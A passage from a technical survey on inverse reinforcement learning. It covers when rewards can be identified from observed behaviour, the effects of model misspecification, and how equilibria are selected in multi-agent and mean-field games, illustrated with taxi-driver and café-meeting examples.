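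Suppose a taxi driver leaves the station 70% of the time and stays at the airport 90% of the time, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1. Two of the rewards that fit are:

| Hour's move | Probability | Reward if v is 0 at both ranks | Reward if v is 0 at the station, 10 at the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at station | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Station to airport | 0.7 | −0.36 | −9.36 |
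| Stay at airport | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Airport to station | 0.1 | −2.30 | 7.70 |

Unlike under exact optimality, how often the driver chooses each action now affects which rewards fit, because those frequencies determine how the Q-values of the actions in a state compare. The observer still can't tell how much of a Q-value comes from the immediate reward for the action and how much from later rewards.

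### Swapping two destinations

Suppose a driver at a junction can take road L to place X or road R to place Y, and the trip ends at either place. There is no discounting and the temperature is 1. One possible reward is 1 for being at X and 0 otherwise. Another is 1 for taking L, perhaps because the road is pleasant, and 0 otherwise. Under both rewards, the driver earns a total of 1 by taking L and 0 by taking R, and so takes L with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.731.

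The city then swaps the destinations, so that L leads to Y and R to X. A driver who wants to reach X now takes L with probability 0.269, while a driver who likes L still takes it with probability 0.731. A record from before the swap, however long, gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

Many other rewards also fit. Let taking L pay 1 − k and being at X pay k, which again adds up to 1 before the swap. Afterwards the probability of L is

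1 / (1 + e^(2k − 1)),

and by choosing k the forecaster can get any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The cost of a bad choice can be high. If the driver wants X and the forecaster assumes a liking for L, the expected log-loss after the swap is 1.04, against 0.69 for a coin toss and 0.58 for a forecaster with the right reward.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) considers a safer kind of change, which removes some actions and leaves the destinations of the others alone. All the rewards that fit the original policy then give the same new policy, because shaping still adds the same amount to every remaining action's Q-value in a state. If the airport closes, for example, the forecaster can use the driver's occasional choices of the hospital or the station to tell which rank comes second. This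 forecast depends on the exponential rule, which predicted poorly when Bobu and colleagues gave people extra routes.

van der Laan and colleagues also prove that the difference in return between any two policies is the same under every fitting reward, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay as they were. An analyst can therefore estimate how much a driver would lose by always staying at the station, without knowing what the driver likes about the alternatives.

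### When a constant reward no longer fits

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often illustrate the ambiguity with a constant reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues object in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this example gives the "wrongful impression" that the reward is never identifiable. In the soft model, a constant reward cannot explain the driver who favours one of the roundabout's three exits.

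Identifiability can be defined at two levels. A model is weakly identifiable if the observer can find the total reward of every path from the same start, up to a constant. It is strongly identifiable if the observer can find the reward of every action in every state, up to a single constant.

Weak identifiability always holds on a map where every turn succeeds and all trips have the same start and number of steps. A path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the logarithm of the ratio of two paths' probabilities equals the difference between their totals. At the junction this gives ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, the correct difference. But the swap creates two new paths, L to Y and R to X, whose totals can't be worked out from the old ones. To predict the driver after the swap, the observer needs to know how much of each old total came from the road and how much from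 the destination.

Kim and colleagues found conditions under which the observer can learn this too. The task must have a known, finite number of steps, and the reward must be the same function at every step. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, and the task is long enough, the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the map is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. Having one place where the agent can stay put is enough to make the map aperiodic, so they advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stand still.

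This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which concerns an endless task with one unchanging policy. In a task that ends, the agent acts differently as the end approaches, so the observer sees several policies for the same reward. Suppose a taxi driver can work at a station or an airport, starts at the station, and decides each hour for two hours whether to stay or drive to the other place, with no discounting and a temperature of 1. The driver's choices in the last hour depend only on immediate rewards. If the driver is then equally likely to stay or leave at each place, the two actions must have the same reward there. If the driver leaves the station with probability 0.731 in the first hour, the rewards at the airport must be 1 higher than those at the station. Only a constant added to all four rewards remains unknown.

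The ambiguity returns if the reward can differ from hour to hour, since the first hour's choice might reflect a temporary dislike of the station. Random transitions can also prevent identification. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random. The agent cannot influence where it goes, so the soft-optimal policy is uniform whether all states have the same reward or one has a reward 10 higher than the rest. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random transitions when the available actions are varied enough.

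A known last step is a strong assumption when modelling people. A tired driver may dislike long trips only at the end of a shift, but an observer who assumed an unchanging reward would infer that the driver dislikes them all day.

### Learning from several demonstrators

Let a be how much more taking L pays than taking R, and b how much more X pays than Y. If a driver reaches the destination one step later and discounts it by γ, then before the swap

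ln [P(L) / P(R)] = a + γb.

Observing a single driver gives one equation with two unknowns, a and b. Observing another driver with the same tastes but a different discount factor gives a second equation. If both drivers want X, so that a = 0 and b = 1, a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 takes L on 71% of trips, and a driver with a discount factor of 0.5 takes it on 62%. If both like the road itself, each takes it on 73% of trips. Observing a driver after the swap would also give a second equation, because the sign of b changes.

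Cao and colleagues prove that a reward can be identified up to an additive constant from two soft-optimal demonstrators who share it, provided that their discount factors or transition probabilities make their environments different enough. Amin and Singh's experimenter, who could also change the environment, could identify the reward only up to a constant and a scale. In Cao and colleagues' setting, the known temperature fixes the scale.

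Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "different enough" into a test that a computer can run. The reward formula must give the same r(s, a) for both demonstrators, so the observer can set the two versions equal:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = τ ln π₂(a | s) − τ ln π₁(a | s).

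There is one such equation for each state and action, and there are 2n unknown values. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients on the left has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, and it can't reach 2n because the constant always remains undetermined. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, which is the required 2n − 1. The condition also held for two demonstrators on a grid of 100 squares, both when they differed only in discount factor and when they differed only in the chance of a misdirected move.

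Even when the test is passed, the estimate can be inaccurate if the discount factors are close together. At the junction, b is the difference between the two drivers' log-odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. With 2,000 recorded trips for each driver, the difference in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.07. The standard error of b is then 0.17 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but 7 if they are 0.9 and 0.89, which is too large to be useful when the true value is 1.

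Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of demonstrators if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of their actions. Suppose every action earns 5 more units of reward when it rains. The demonstrators can't make it rain, so the bonus never affects their choices and can't be inferred from any record of their behaviour.

The same argument shows why a forecaster may not need the full reward. An undetectable bonus for rain doesn't affect predictions of how people drive, as long as drivers can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether all the rewards that fit the observed demonstrators lead to the same policy in a given new environment. In a simulated grid with wind from four directions, the reward was never identifiable. But with four demonstrators who faced different wind distributions, every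 reward that fit their behaviour led to the right policy for any other distribution.

A similar result appeared in a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity fluctuates regardless of what the firm does. Data from two levels of volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, too low to identify the reward, which required rank 799. The data still determined how the firm would invest at a third, much higher level of volatility. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment) identified it exactly.

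All these tests require the demonstrators to share one reward and the observer to know their discount factors. Two drivers who differ in patience may well have different rewards too. Choices alone do not generally reveal the discount factor, so van der Laan and colleagues treat it as given. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one demonstrator while the environment changes, which makes it easier to defend the assumption that the reward stays the same. A road closure would provide such data if drivers had time to adapt to it.

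### Choosing one reward by assumption

An analyst with a single demonstrator has to add an assumption to identify the reward, such as that it depends only on the state. At the junction this rules out a liking for L itself, so the driver must want X. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption is partly testable. The reward has to satisfy one equation for each state and action, with only one unknown for each state, so many observed policies have no solution. When a solution exists, it is unique up to a constant only if the actions differ enough in the states they lead to.

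Economists more often fix the reward of one reference action in each state. If the analyst assumes that an empty drive between the ranks has zero reward, the formula gives the taxi driver in the table a unique reward for an hour's work, 0.07 at the station and 1.28 at the airport. van der Laan and colleagues extend the method to any known average of the rewards in each state. They describe the result as the true reward only if the true reward meets the assumed condition. If drivers dislike the empty drive to the airport enough that its true reward is −1, the correct figures are −0.45 and 0.80.

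In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose, of the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest average square over the demonstrator's visits. This criterion always selects exactly one reward, which they present as a representative of those that fit, without claiming it is the demonstrator's own. For a single undiscounted trip through the junction, the criterion divides the preference equally, so L's reward is ½ higher than R's and X's is ½ higher than Y's.

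Lazzati and Metelli average the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour, using a prior that makes all policies equally likely. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, this average, called the centroid, is the logarithm of the policy, up to scale. Under the prior, each state's value ranges equally far above and below zero, so the value terms cancel and only ln π remains. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal and its policy is deterministic, the centroid in each state it visits is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others.

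Here is what these choices imply for the driver after the swap:

| Assumption | Difference it assigns to the roads | Difference it assigns to the places | Probability of L after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward depends only on the place | 0 | 1 | 0.269 |
| Smallest average square | ½ | ½ | 0.500 |
| One reference action pays 0 in each state | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |
| Average of the fitting rewards | 1 | 0 | 0.731 |

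The reference action gives 0.731 because the driver has only one action at X or Y, and the assumption sets that action's reward to zero at both. The centroid assigns reward to the demonstrated actions themselves. In a simulation by Lazzati and Metelli, the demonstrator moved right for a few squares and stopped. The researchers then reversed the controls, so that "right" moved the agent left. The policy planned with the centroid still repeated the demonstrated actions as far as it could, which would poorly predict the behaviour of someone heading for a particular square.

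Preferring simple rewards would not break the tie in the junction example, because "1 at X" and "1 for L" each have a single non-zero entry. Simplicity is more useful when a reward changes over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and extends each period for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy throughout it. They prove this gives the smallest possible number of changes.

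In a separate method, they also assume that the rewards at different times are mixtures of a few unknown features. To test how well such a reward transfers to a new environment, they learned rewards on an open five-by-five grid, then used them to predict how an agent with the same true reward would behave on grids with barriers or sticky squares.

| Basis of the forecast | Log-loss with barriers | Log-loss with sticky squares |
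|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.250 | 1.222 |
| Reward built from few features | 1.252 | 1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | 1.285 | 1.302 |
| Maximum entropy with an unchanging reward | 1.324 | 1.328 |

The last method did worse than keeping the old policy, even though Shehab and colleagues gave it the true features. Its reward had to stay fixed over time, while the agent's reward changed. A wrong assumption about the reward can therefore make predictions worse than using no reward at all. However, the test favoured the method with few features, because the simulated reward really was a mixture of two features. Every method also learned from the exact policy.

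### How much data the estimates need

Recent results show how fast an estimate approaches its target once an assumption has singled out that target. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded paths, as does the gap in log-loss. The result covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It also assumes identifiability, meaning that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If no weights describe the demonstrator exactly, the estimate approaches the best-fitting ones. They show that no method can improve on this rate when the model is correct and each action has only one possible outcome, but leave open whether the same is true when transitions are random.

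Belomestny and colleagues drop the features and assume only that the soft Q-values vary smoothly with the state. The squared error of their estimate then shrinks roughly as

N^(−2β/(2β + d)),

where N is the number of recorded steps, d the number of dimensions of the state and β a measure of smoothness. With β = 2 and two dimensions, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data. With ten dimensions it takes about 3,200 times as much, whereas the weights on known features need only ten times as much. The observer must also know the temperature and the discount factor, and the demonstrator's behaviour must settle quickly into a stable pattern of visits.

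For questions that don't require the whole reward, van der Laan and colleagues construct confidence intervals whose width shrinks as 1/√n, even when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy and the transitions. This requires the models to be accurate enough and every action to have a probability safely above zero. The intervals measure only sampling error, so if an analyst normalised the junction wrongly, more data would narrow the interval around the wrong preference.

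Learning the reward takes more data when some actions are rare, because the formula contains ln π, which changes steeply near zero. Lazzati and Metelli give sample sizes that are sufficient for estimating their centroids. With 100 states, five actions, 95% confidence, and paths long enough that each state appears in at least a tenth of them, 76 paths are enough to find the centroid exactly for an exactly optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy. For a soft-optimal demonstrator whose rarest action has a probability of 5%, the bound is about 36 million paths for an accuracy of 0.1. The true requirement may be far lower, but simulations by Shehab and colleagues needed 8 million paths to find all five changes in a reward on 25 squares. With 1 million paths, they found 3.5 on average.

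### When the model of behaviour is wrong

The results so far assume that the observer has the right model of how the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the observer draws a false conclusion about the reward. They count an inferred reward as correct if it is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand. Depending on the purpose, the two rewards must have the same optimal policies or rank all policies in the same order.

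Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions by an exponential rule. Even if the demonstrator follows a different rule, the observer can still infer the correct optimal policies, as long as the demonstrator's most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. This works because the observer infers Q-values in the same order as the action frequencies. The observer can get the order of all policies right only if the demonstrator follows the exponential rule, though the temperature may differ from the assumed one.

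The assumption of exact optimality leaves no room for deviations in the demonstrator's behaviour. Even if the demonstrator uses every optimal action equally often, each set of optimal actions corresponds to only one policy, so an observer who sees any other policy will infer the wrong set or find no reward that fits.

Knowing which action is best is not enough to predict behaviour. Suppose three exits are worth 5, 1 and 0, and a driver takes the best one on 70% of trips and each of the others on 15%, however large the differences in worth are. An observer who assumes the exponential rule correctly infers that the first exit is best, but estimates its advantage over each of the others as ln(0.70/0.15), or 1.54. If the city adds a toll of 2 to that exit, it is still the best, so the driver still takes it on 70% of trips, but the observer predicts 24%.

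Skalse and Abate also show that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, because shaping under one discount factor is not shaping under another. Suppose drivers at the original junction take L on 73% of trips and discount the destination by 0.9, but the observer assumes they discount it by 0.5. A reward of 3.5 for L and −5 for X fits the observed trips, because 3.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 1. With the drivers' real discount factor, the same reward gives 3.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −1, which makes R the better road. The observer's forecast for the original junction stays correct as long as they keep using 0.5, but their conclusion about what the drivers want is wrong, and any forecast that depends on it may be wrong too.

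A smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same problem if the rewards are large enough. In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that slight departures from the assumed model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Limiting the size of the rewards reduces this risk, but the analyst must then justify the limit.

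An analyst cannot detect such mistakes with data from one environment, because every policy that uses all the actions is soft-optimal for some reward, but data from several demonstrators can reveal them. Suppose drivers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 take L on 71% and 62% of trips. The equation for the junction then implies that a driver with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.7 takes L on about 67% of trips. If that driver takes L on only half of trips, no reward fits all three drivers, and the analyst has to drop the assumption of shared tastes, the assumed discount factors or the soft-optimal model.

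## Several agents and several equilibria

When a driver's reward depends on what other drivers do, the reward alone no longer determines which actions are best. Game theorists look for an equilibrium instead of an optimal policy. In a Nash equilibrium, players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of actions and tells each player only their own part, and none can gain by deviating alone. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, give the traffic light as the textbook example, since a driver who sees red does best to stop if the cross traffic has green. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

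If each agent's payoff is the same in every outcome, no agent can gain by changing strategy, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Many games also have several equilibria when payoffs differ between outcomes.

### Two drivers who want to meet

Suppose two taxi drivers want to have lunch together at café A or café B and cannot phone each other. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Both tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, because a driver whose colleague tosses a coin has an even chance of meeting them at either café.

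This ambiguity does not depend on an exact tie. When both drivers go to A, each has a single best action. If the reward for meeting at A were 1.01 instead of 1, there would still be three Nash equilibria, though the coin in the mixed one would be slightly biased. So the argument that ties are rare when rewards are drawn at random does not help here.

There are also infinitely many correlated equilibria. A driver told to go to A will obey if the colleague is at least as likely to be at A as at B, and the same holds for B. So a distribution over the four outcomes is a correlated equilibrium exactly when each outcome where the drivers meet is at least as likely as each outcome where they miss each other.

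*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) argues that correlated equilibria avoid the need to select an equilibrium, because the device coordinates the players. That is true for the players, who hear the device's recommendations, but a forecaster who doesn't hear them still has to guess their probabilities. The paper also proves that there is only one correlated equilibrium if some strategy is strictly best whatever the others do. For example, going to A would be strictly best if lunch there were worth an extra 2 to each driver, with or without company.

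### The most random correlated equilibrium

Ortiz and colleagues propose choosing the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. There is only one, because averaging two correlated equilibria gives another, and entropy is strictly concave. The argument fails for Nash equilibria, which require the players to choose independently. Averaging "both at A" and "both at B" gives two drivers who always go to the same café, so their choices are not independent.

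In the meeting game, the maximum entropy correlated equilibrium gives each outcome a probability of ¼, so the drivers miss each other half the time. The forecast would be the same if the payoffs were constant, so knowing that the drivers want to meet has not changed it. The forecast's log-loss is ln 4, or 1.39, whatever the drivers do. If they always meet, half the time at each café, a forecaster who knew this would have a log-loss of 0.69.

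The payoffs matter only when the uniform distribution is not an equilibrium. Suppose that meeting at A now pays 2 and meeting at B still pays 1. A driver told to go to B will obey only if the colleague is at least twice as likely to be at B as at A. Ortiz and colleagues show that each outcome's probability is then proportional to

exp(−Σ λG),

where G is what a player would gain by switching actions in that outcome. There is a separate λ for each possible switch, and it is zero unless the player is indifferent about making the switch. Here, λ is (ln 2)/4 for switching from B to A and zero for switching from A to B.

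| Outcome | Σ λG | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both at A | 0 | 0.261 |
| Both at B | −0.347 | 0.369 |
| First at A, second at B | 0.347 | 0.185 |
| First at B, second at A | 0.347 | 0.185 |

The model predicts that the drivers will meet more often at B, the café they like less. Maximising entropy favours giving some probability to missed meetings, but a driver told to go to B would then do better by going to A unless the colleague was usually at B. The drivers' average payoff is 0.89 each, though they could get 2 each by always going to A. Ortiz and colleagues note that the maximum entropy equilibrium does not always have the highest total payoff.

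Other criteria also give a unique answer. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) maximises Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In this game, that gives probability 3/11 to both agents being at A, 4/11 to both being at B, and 2/11 to each of the two ways they can miss each other. The two forecasts are close. Both criteria always select a single equilibrium, so uniqueness is no reason to prefer one over the other.

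There is little evidence that people or learning algorithms settle on the maximum entropy equilibrium. Some simple learning rules bring average play into the set of correlated equilibria, but in preliminary experiments by Ortiz and colleagues, play under such rules did not seem to settle on any particular equilibrium.

The case for the criterion is that it limits the worst-case loss. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011) used causal entropy to extend this guarantee to games played over several steps. They also tested the criterion in 100 randomly generated games with three agents and 100 with four, alongside six rules that select an equilibrium by its payoffs, for example by maximising the total or one agent's share. They measured how well each of the seven rules predicted play under the other six.

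| Average log-loss in bits | Three agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | 1.97 | 3.48 |
| Payoff rules | 2.52 to 2.83 | 4.18 to 5.93 |
| Uniform guess | 3.00 | 4.00 |

With four agents, every payoff rule did worse than a uniform guess. The scores also understate the rules' errors, because they exclude outcomes to which a rule gave zero probability. For the rule that maximised the total payoff, this excluded 17.6% of outcomes with four agents. But a forecaster with a rough idea of the agents' motives could sometimes do better than maximum entropy. When three agents played by a rule that maximised agent 1's lead over agent 2, predictions from the rule that favoured agent 1 had a loss of 1.80, against 1.97 for maximum entropy.

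### Fitting a game to observed play

So far the forecaster has known the payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, in *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, asked how to predict play from past outcomes when the payoffs are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights. They used regret in place of optimality. A player's regret for a switch is the average amount the player would gain by taking one action whenever the device recommended another.

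In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) require a forecast of the players' behaviour to have no more regret than the observed play under any payoff weights. If the players were close to an equilibrium for their true payoffs, the forecast will be about as close. They express the requirement as a set of linear constraints. Infinitely many distributions generally satisfy these constraints, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which has the smallest worst-case log-loss among behaviours that meet the requirement.

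The requirement can discard a lot of information. Suppose the two drivers have met at A every day on record, and the only feature is whether they meet. If each of the four outcomes has probability ¼, neither driver can change the chance of meeting by switching, so regret is zero whatever weight the drivers put on meeting. The uniform distribution therefore satisfies the requirement, and the forecast is that drivers who have always met will miss each other half the time.

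An extended version of the paper, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, allows stricter constraints. For the drivers who always meet at A, they give these forecasts:

| What the forecast must preserve | Both at A | Both at B | Miss each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more regret than observed | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| The same, plus average payoffs | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| The regret of every switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |

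The last row reproduces the record exactly. *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games* warns that, with few players, this constraint can have more free parameters than there are outcomes, which makes generalising hard.

*Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games* also gives an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction and each can stop or go straight. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and each driver loses 10 in a collision. In the observed play, one driver goes 60% of the time and the other goes the remaining 40%, so they never collide. The fitted forecast gives a 33% chance to each driver going alone, 30% to both stopping and almost 4% to a collision. Waugh and colleagues call this forecast a correlated equilibrium, but the printed figures fall slightly short of one, because a driver told to go has a 10% chance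 of colliding and would gain 0.1 on average by stopping instead.

Using regret helps most when there are few observations. The extended paper simulates seven drivers who each choose one of four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The regret-based model came close to its best performance after 16 observations, while counting outcomes needed about 10,000 to predict better. Counting eventually did better because the simulated drivers had chosen an equilibrium with a high total payoff, and the regret constraints did not include that preference.

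Waugh and colleagues then changed the game and compared their model's forecasts with those of logistic regression on the payoff features, which does not model how the drivers respond to one another.

| Change to the routing game | Log-loss, logistic regression | Log-loss, regret-based model |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| Extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Petrol shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
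| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have scored about 2.7.

The results with real decisions are more mixed. In a laboratory game at Harvard, groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that paid less as more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, the regret-based model beat logistic regression at every sample size. When both models were also given summaries of earlier rounds, the gap narrowed, and logistic regression did better on small samples.

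Waugh and colleagues also predicted when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. Compared with a forecast that ignored the counties' features, logistic regression reduced the log-loss by 2.6%, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning for individual chains by 4.3%, and the regret-based model by 6.3%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the differences between them came entirely from predicting which one would.

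These experiments support taking the other players into account. They provide less evidence for using entropy to choose an equilibrium, because none of them compares entropy with another criterion under the same regret constraints.

### Entropy in each player's objective

Adding causal entropy to the reward always gives a unique policy for a single driver, but adding it to every player's payoff does not always give a unique equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium of a game with such entropy terms is also known as a logit quantal response equilibrium (*A Coupled Optimization Framework for Correlated Equilibria in Normal-Form Game*, 2024). In this equilibrium, each player follows the exponential rule, given how the others behave.

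In the original meeting game, where either café pays 1, suppose the colleague goes to A with probability p. Going to A then beats going to B by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. In equilibrium both drivers use the same probability, so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1)/T)),

where T is the temperature. A probability of ½ always solves this equation, but there can be other solutions.

| Temperature | Equilibrium probabilities of going to A |
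|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.855, 0.5, 0.145 |
| 0.25 | 0.979, 0.5, 0.021 |

Near ½, if the colleague becomes one percentage point more likely to go to A, the driver's probability of going there rises by 1/(2T) points. When the temperature T is 0.5 or above, this response is no larger than the change that caused it, and the only equilibrium in this game is ½, which makes the forecast uniform. Below 0.5, a small leaning towards one café reinforces itself. Each driver still has a unique best response to the colleague's behaviour, but more than one pair of responses is mutually consistent.

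Predicting the wrong equilibrium can be worse than guessing at random. Suppose the temperature is 0.25 and the drivers favour A, but the forecaster predicts the equilibrium that favours B. The expected log-loss for each driver is then 3.77, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss and 0.10 for the correct equilibrium. A few recorded lunches would show which café the drivers favour. But if A closes for a month and then reopens, the payoffs and the temperature do not determine whether the drivers go back.

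Several equilibria also complicate the inference of payoffs. Let a meeting pay u instead of 1. Then

ln [p/(1 − p)] = u(2p − 1)/T.

If each driver goes to A on 97.9% of days and T is 0.25, u must be 1. If each goes to A on half of all days, both sides of the equation are zero and any u fits, so two friends in the coin-tossing equilibrium would produce the same record as two strangers who don't care whether they meet.

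### Populations of many similar agents

A mean field game describes a population so large that no single agent affects it noticeably. Each agent's reward depends on their own state and action and on how the population is distributed over the states. In equilibrium, the policy is optimal given that distribution, and the distribution results from everybody following the policy. If many drivers choose between the cafés, and each gets a reward equal to the share of drivers at the same café, the game has the same three Nash equilibria as the meeting game. Adding entropy terms gives the same equation for p as before.

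An earlier method, Mean Field IRL, finds a reward under which the observed equilibrium beats the alternatives by a margin. In *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that the method assumes agents never take suboptimal actions. They also point out that a learned reward may have several equilibria, which leaves the predicted behaviour "under-specified".

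They therefore add entropy to each agent's reward, which gives every agent a unique best policy for any given population. The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only if the weight on entropy is large relative to the rewards. Chen and colleagues set this weight to 1, reasoning that the rewards can be rescaled instead, but rescaling does not make the equilibrium unique. A meeting game with a reward of 4 and a weight of 1 has the same three equilibria as one with a reward of 1 and a weight of 0.25. The guarantee therefore still requires small enough rewards, and Chen and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium.

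Their algorithm estimates the population's distribution from the demonstrations, so the forecast for an individual is unique as long as the population stays as observed. When they tested learned rewards in changed environments, they computed each forecast as a best response to the true new population. The predicted policies were closer to the true ones than those of Mean Field IRL in all five simulated tasks. However, a real forecaster would also have to predict which equilibrium the population reaches.

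In those tests, Chen and colleagues generated the demonstrations from their own model with an entropy weight of 1. They also tried weaker entropy in the original environments. The table gives the total relative entropy between the true and predicted policies, where lower is better.

| Task | Weight 0: Chen | Weight 0: margin | Weight 0.1: Chen | Weight 0.1: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in quality | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
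| Malware spread | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Virus infection | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 9.71 | 9.36 | 7.09 | 8.40 |
| Left or right | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

With exactly optimal agents, the margin method was closer in every task, though sometimes only slightly. Even a small amount of entropy in the demonstrations reversed the ranking. With a weight of zero, the returns of the policies the margin method predicted also varied more from run to run in every task. Chen and colleagues attribute this variation to the method's failure to pick out a single policy.

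### Keeping the equilibrium exact

In *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi use entropy only to choose among exact equilibria. They assume that the demonstrations come from an equilibrium without entropy terms and use them to estimate the population's distribution and the average features. Among the policies that keep this distribution stable and match these features, they choose the one with the highest causal entropy.

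The result is still an exact equilibrium because the chosen policy matches the features and so earns as much as the demonstrators' policy, which was optimal for that population. An equilibrium with entropy terms only approximates one without them. At a temperature of 0.25, for example, 97.9% of drivers go to A instead of all of them.

Suppose every driver goes to A and can get there by either of two equally good roads, and the features do not distinguish the roads. The method keeps everyone at A and splits them evenly between the roads. It does not consider the equilibrium at B, because it takes the population's distribution as given. Anahtarci and his co-authors explain that if the distribution could vary too, the policy might match the features only with a different population, for which it need not be optimal. In the café example, letting the distribution vary would also bring back the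 choice between A and B, since everyone has company at either café.

The method therefore does not assume a unique equilibrium, but it cannot predict where the population will settle after a change. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, state that the demonstrations need only come from some equilibrium. Their extension replaces the weighted sum of a few features with a more flexible reward built from a measure of similarity between situations. In a simulated traffic game where drivers' preferences reversed between states, the recovered policy had less than a tenth of the error produced by a linear reward with a similar number of parameters.

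A 2026 extension, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, covers agents who care about their long-run average reward and do not discount the future. Without a discount factor, repeating the soft Bellman recursion may not bring different starting guesses together. The paper restores this property by subtracting a part shared by all the transition distributions. The remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, which has much the same effect as discounting. In simulations of malware spread and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'. This method, too, takes the population's distribution as known.

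Mean field games can also describe a single agent whose objective is not a simple sum of rewards. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, consider objectives that are concave functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. One example is reward minus a penalty for departing from habit. They imagine an error-prone ship's captain who most prefers port A. The captain heads for port B instead because the route to A passes close to dangerous water. The captain's true reward is outside the usual feasible set, because an agent who maximised only that reward would sail to A.

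An earlier theorem shows that every such problem is equivalent to a mean field game, so Çelikok and colleagues define the feasible rewards through exploitability, the most one agent could gain by deviating while the population's behaviour stays fixed. If 60% of drivers go to A and 40% to B, a driver who chooses in the same proportions gets an average reward of 0.52 for company, while one who always goes to A gets 0.60, so the exploitability is 0.08. A reward is feasible if it makes the exploitability of the observed policy zero. Both the captain's true reward and a constant reward can meet this condition.
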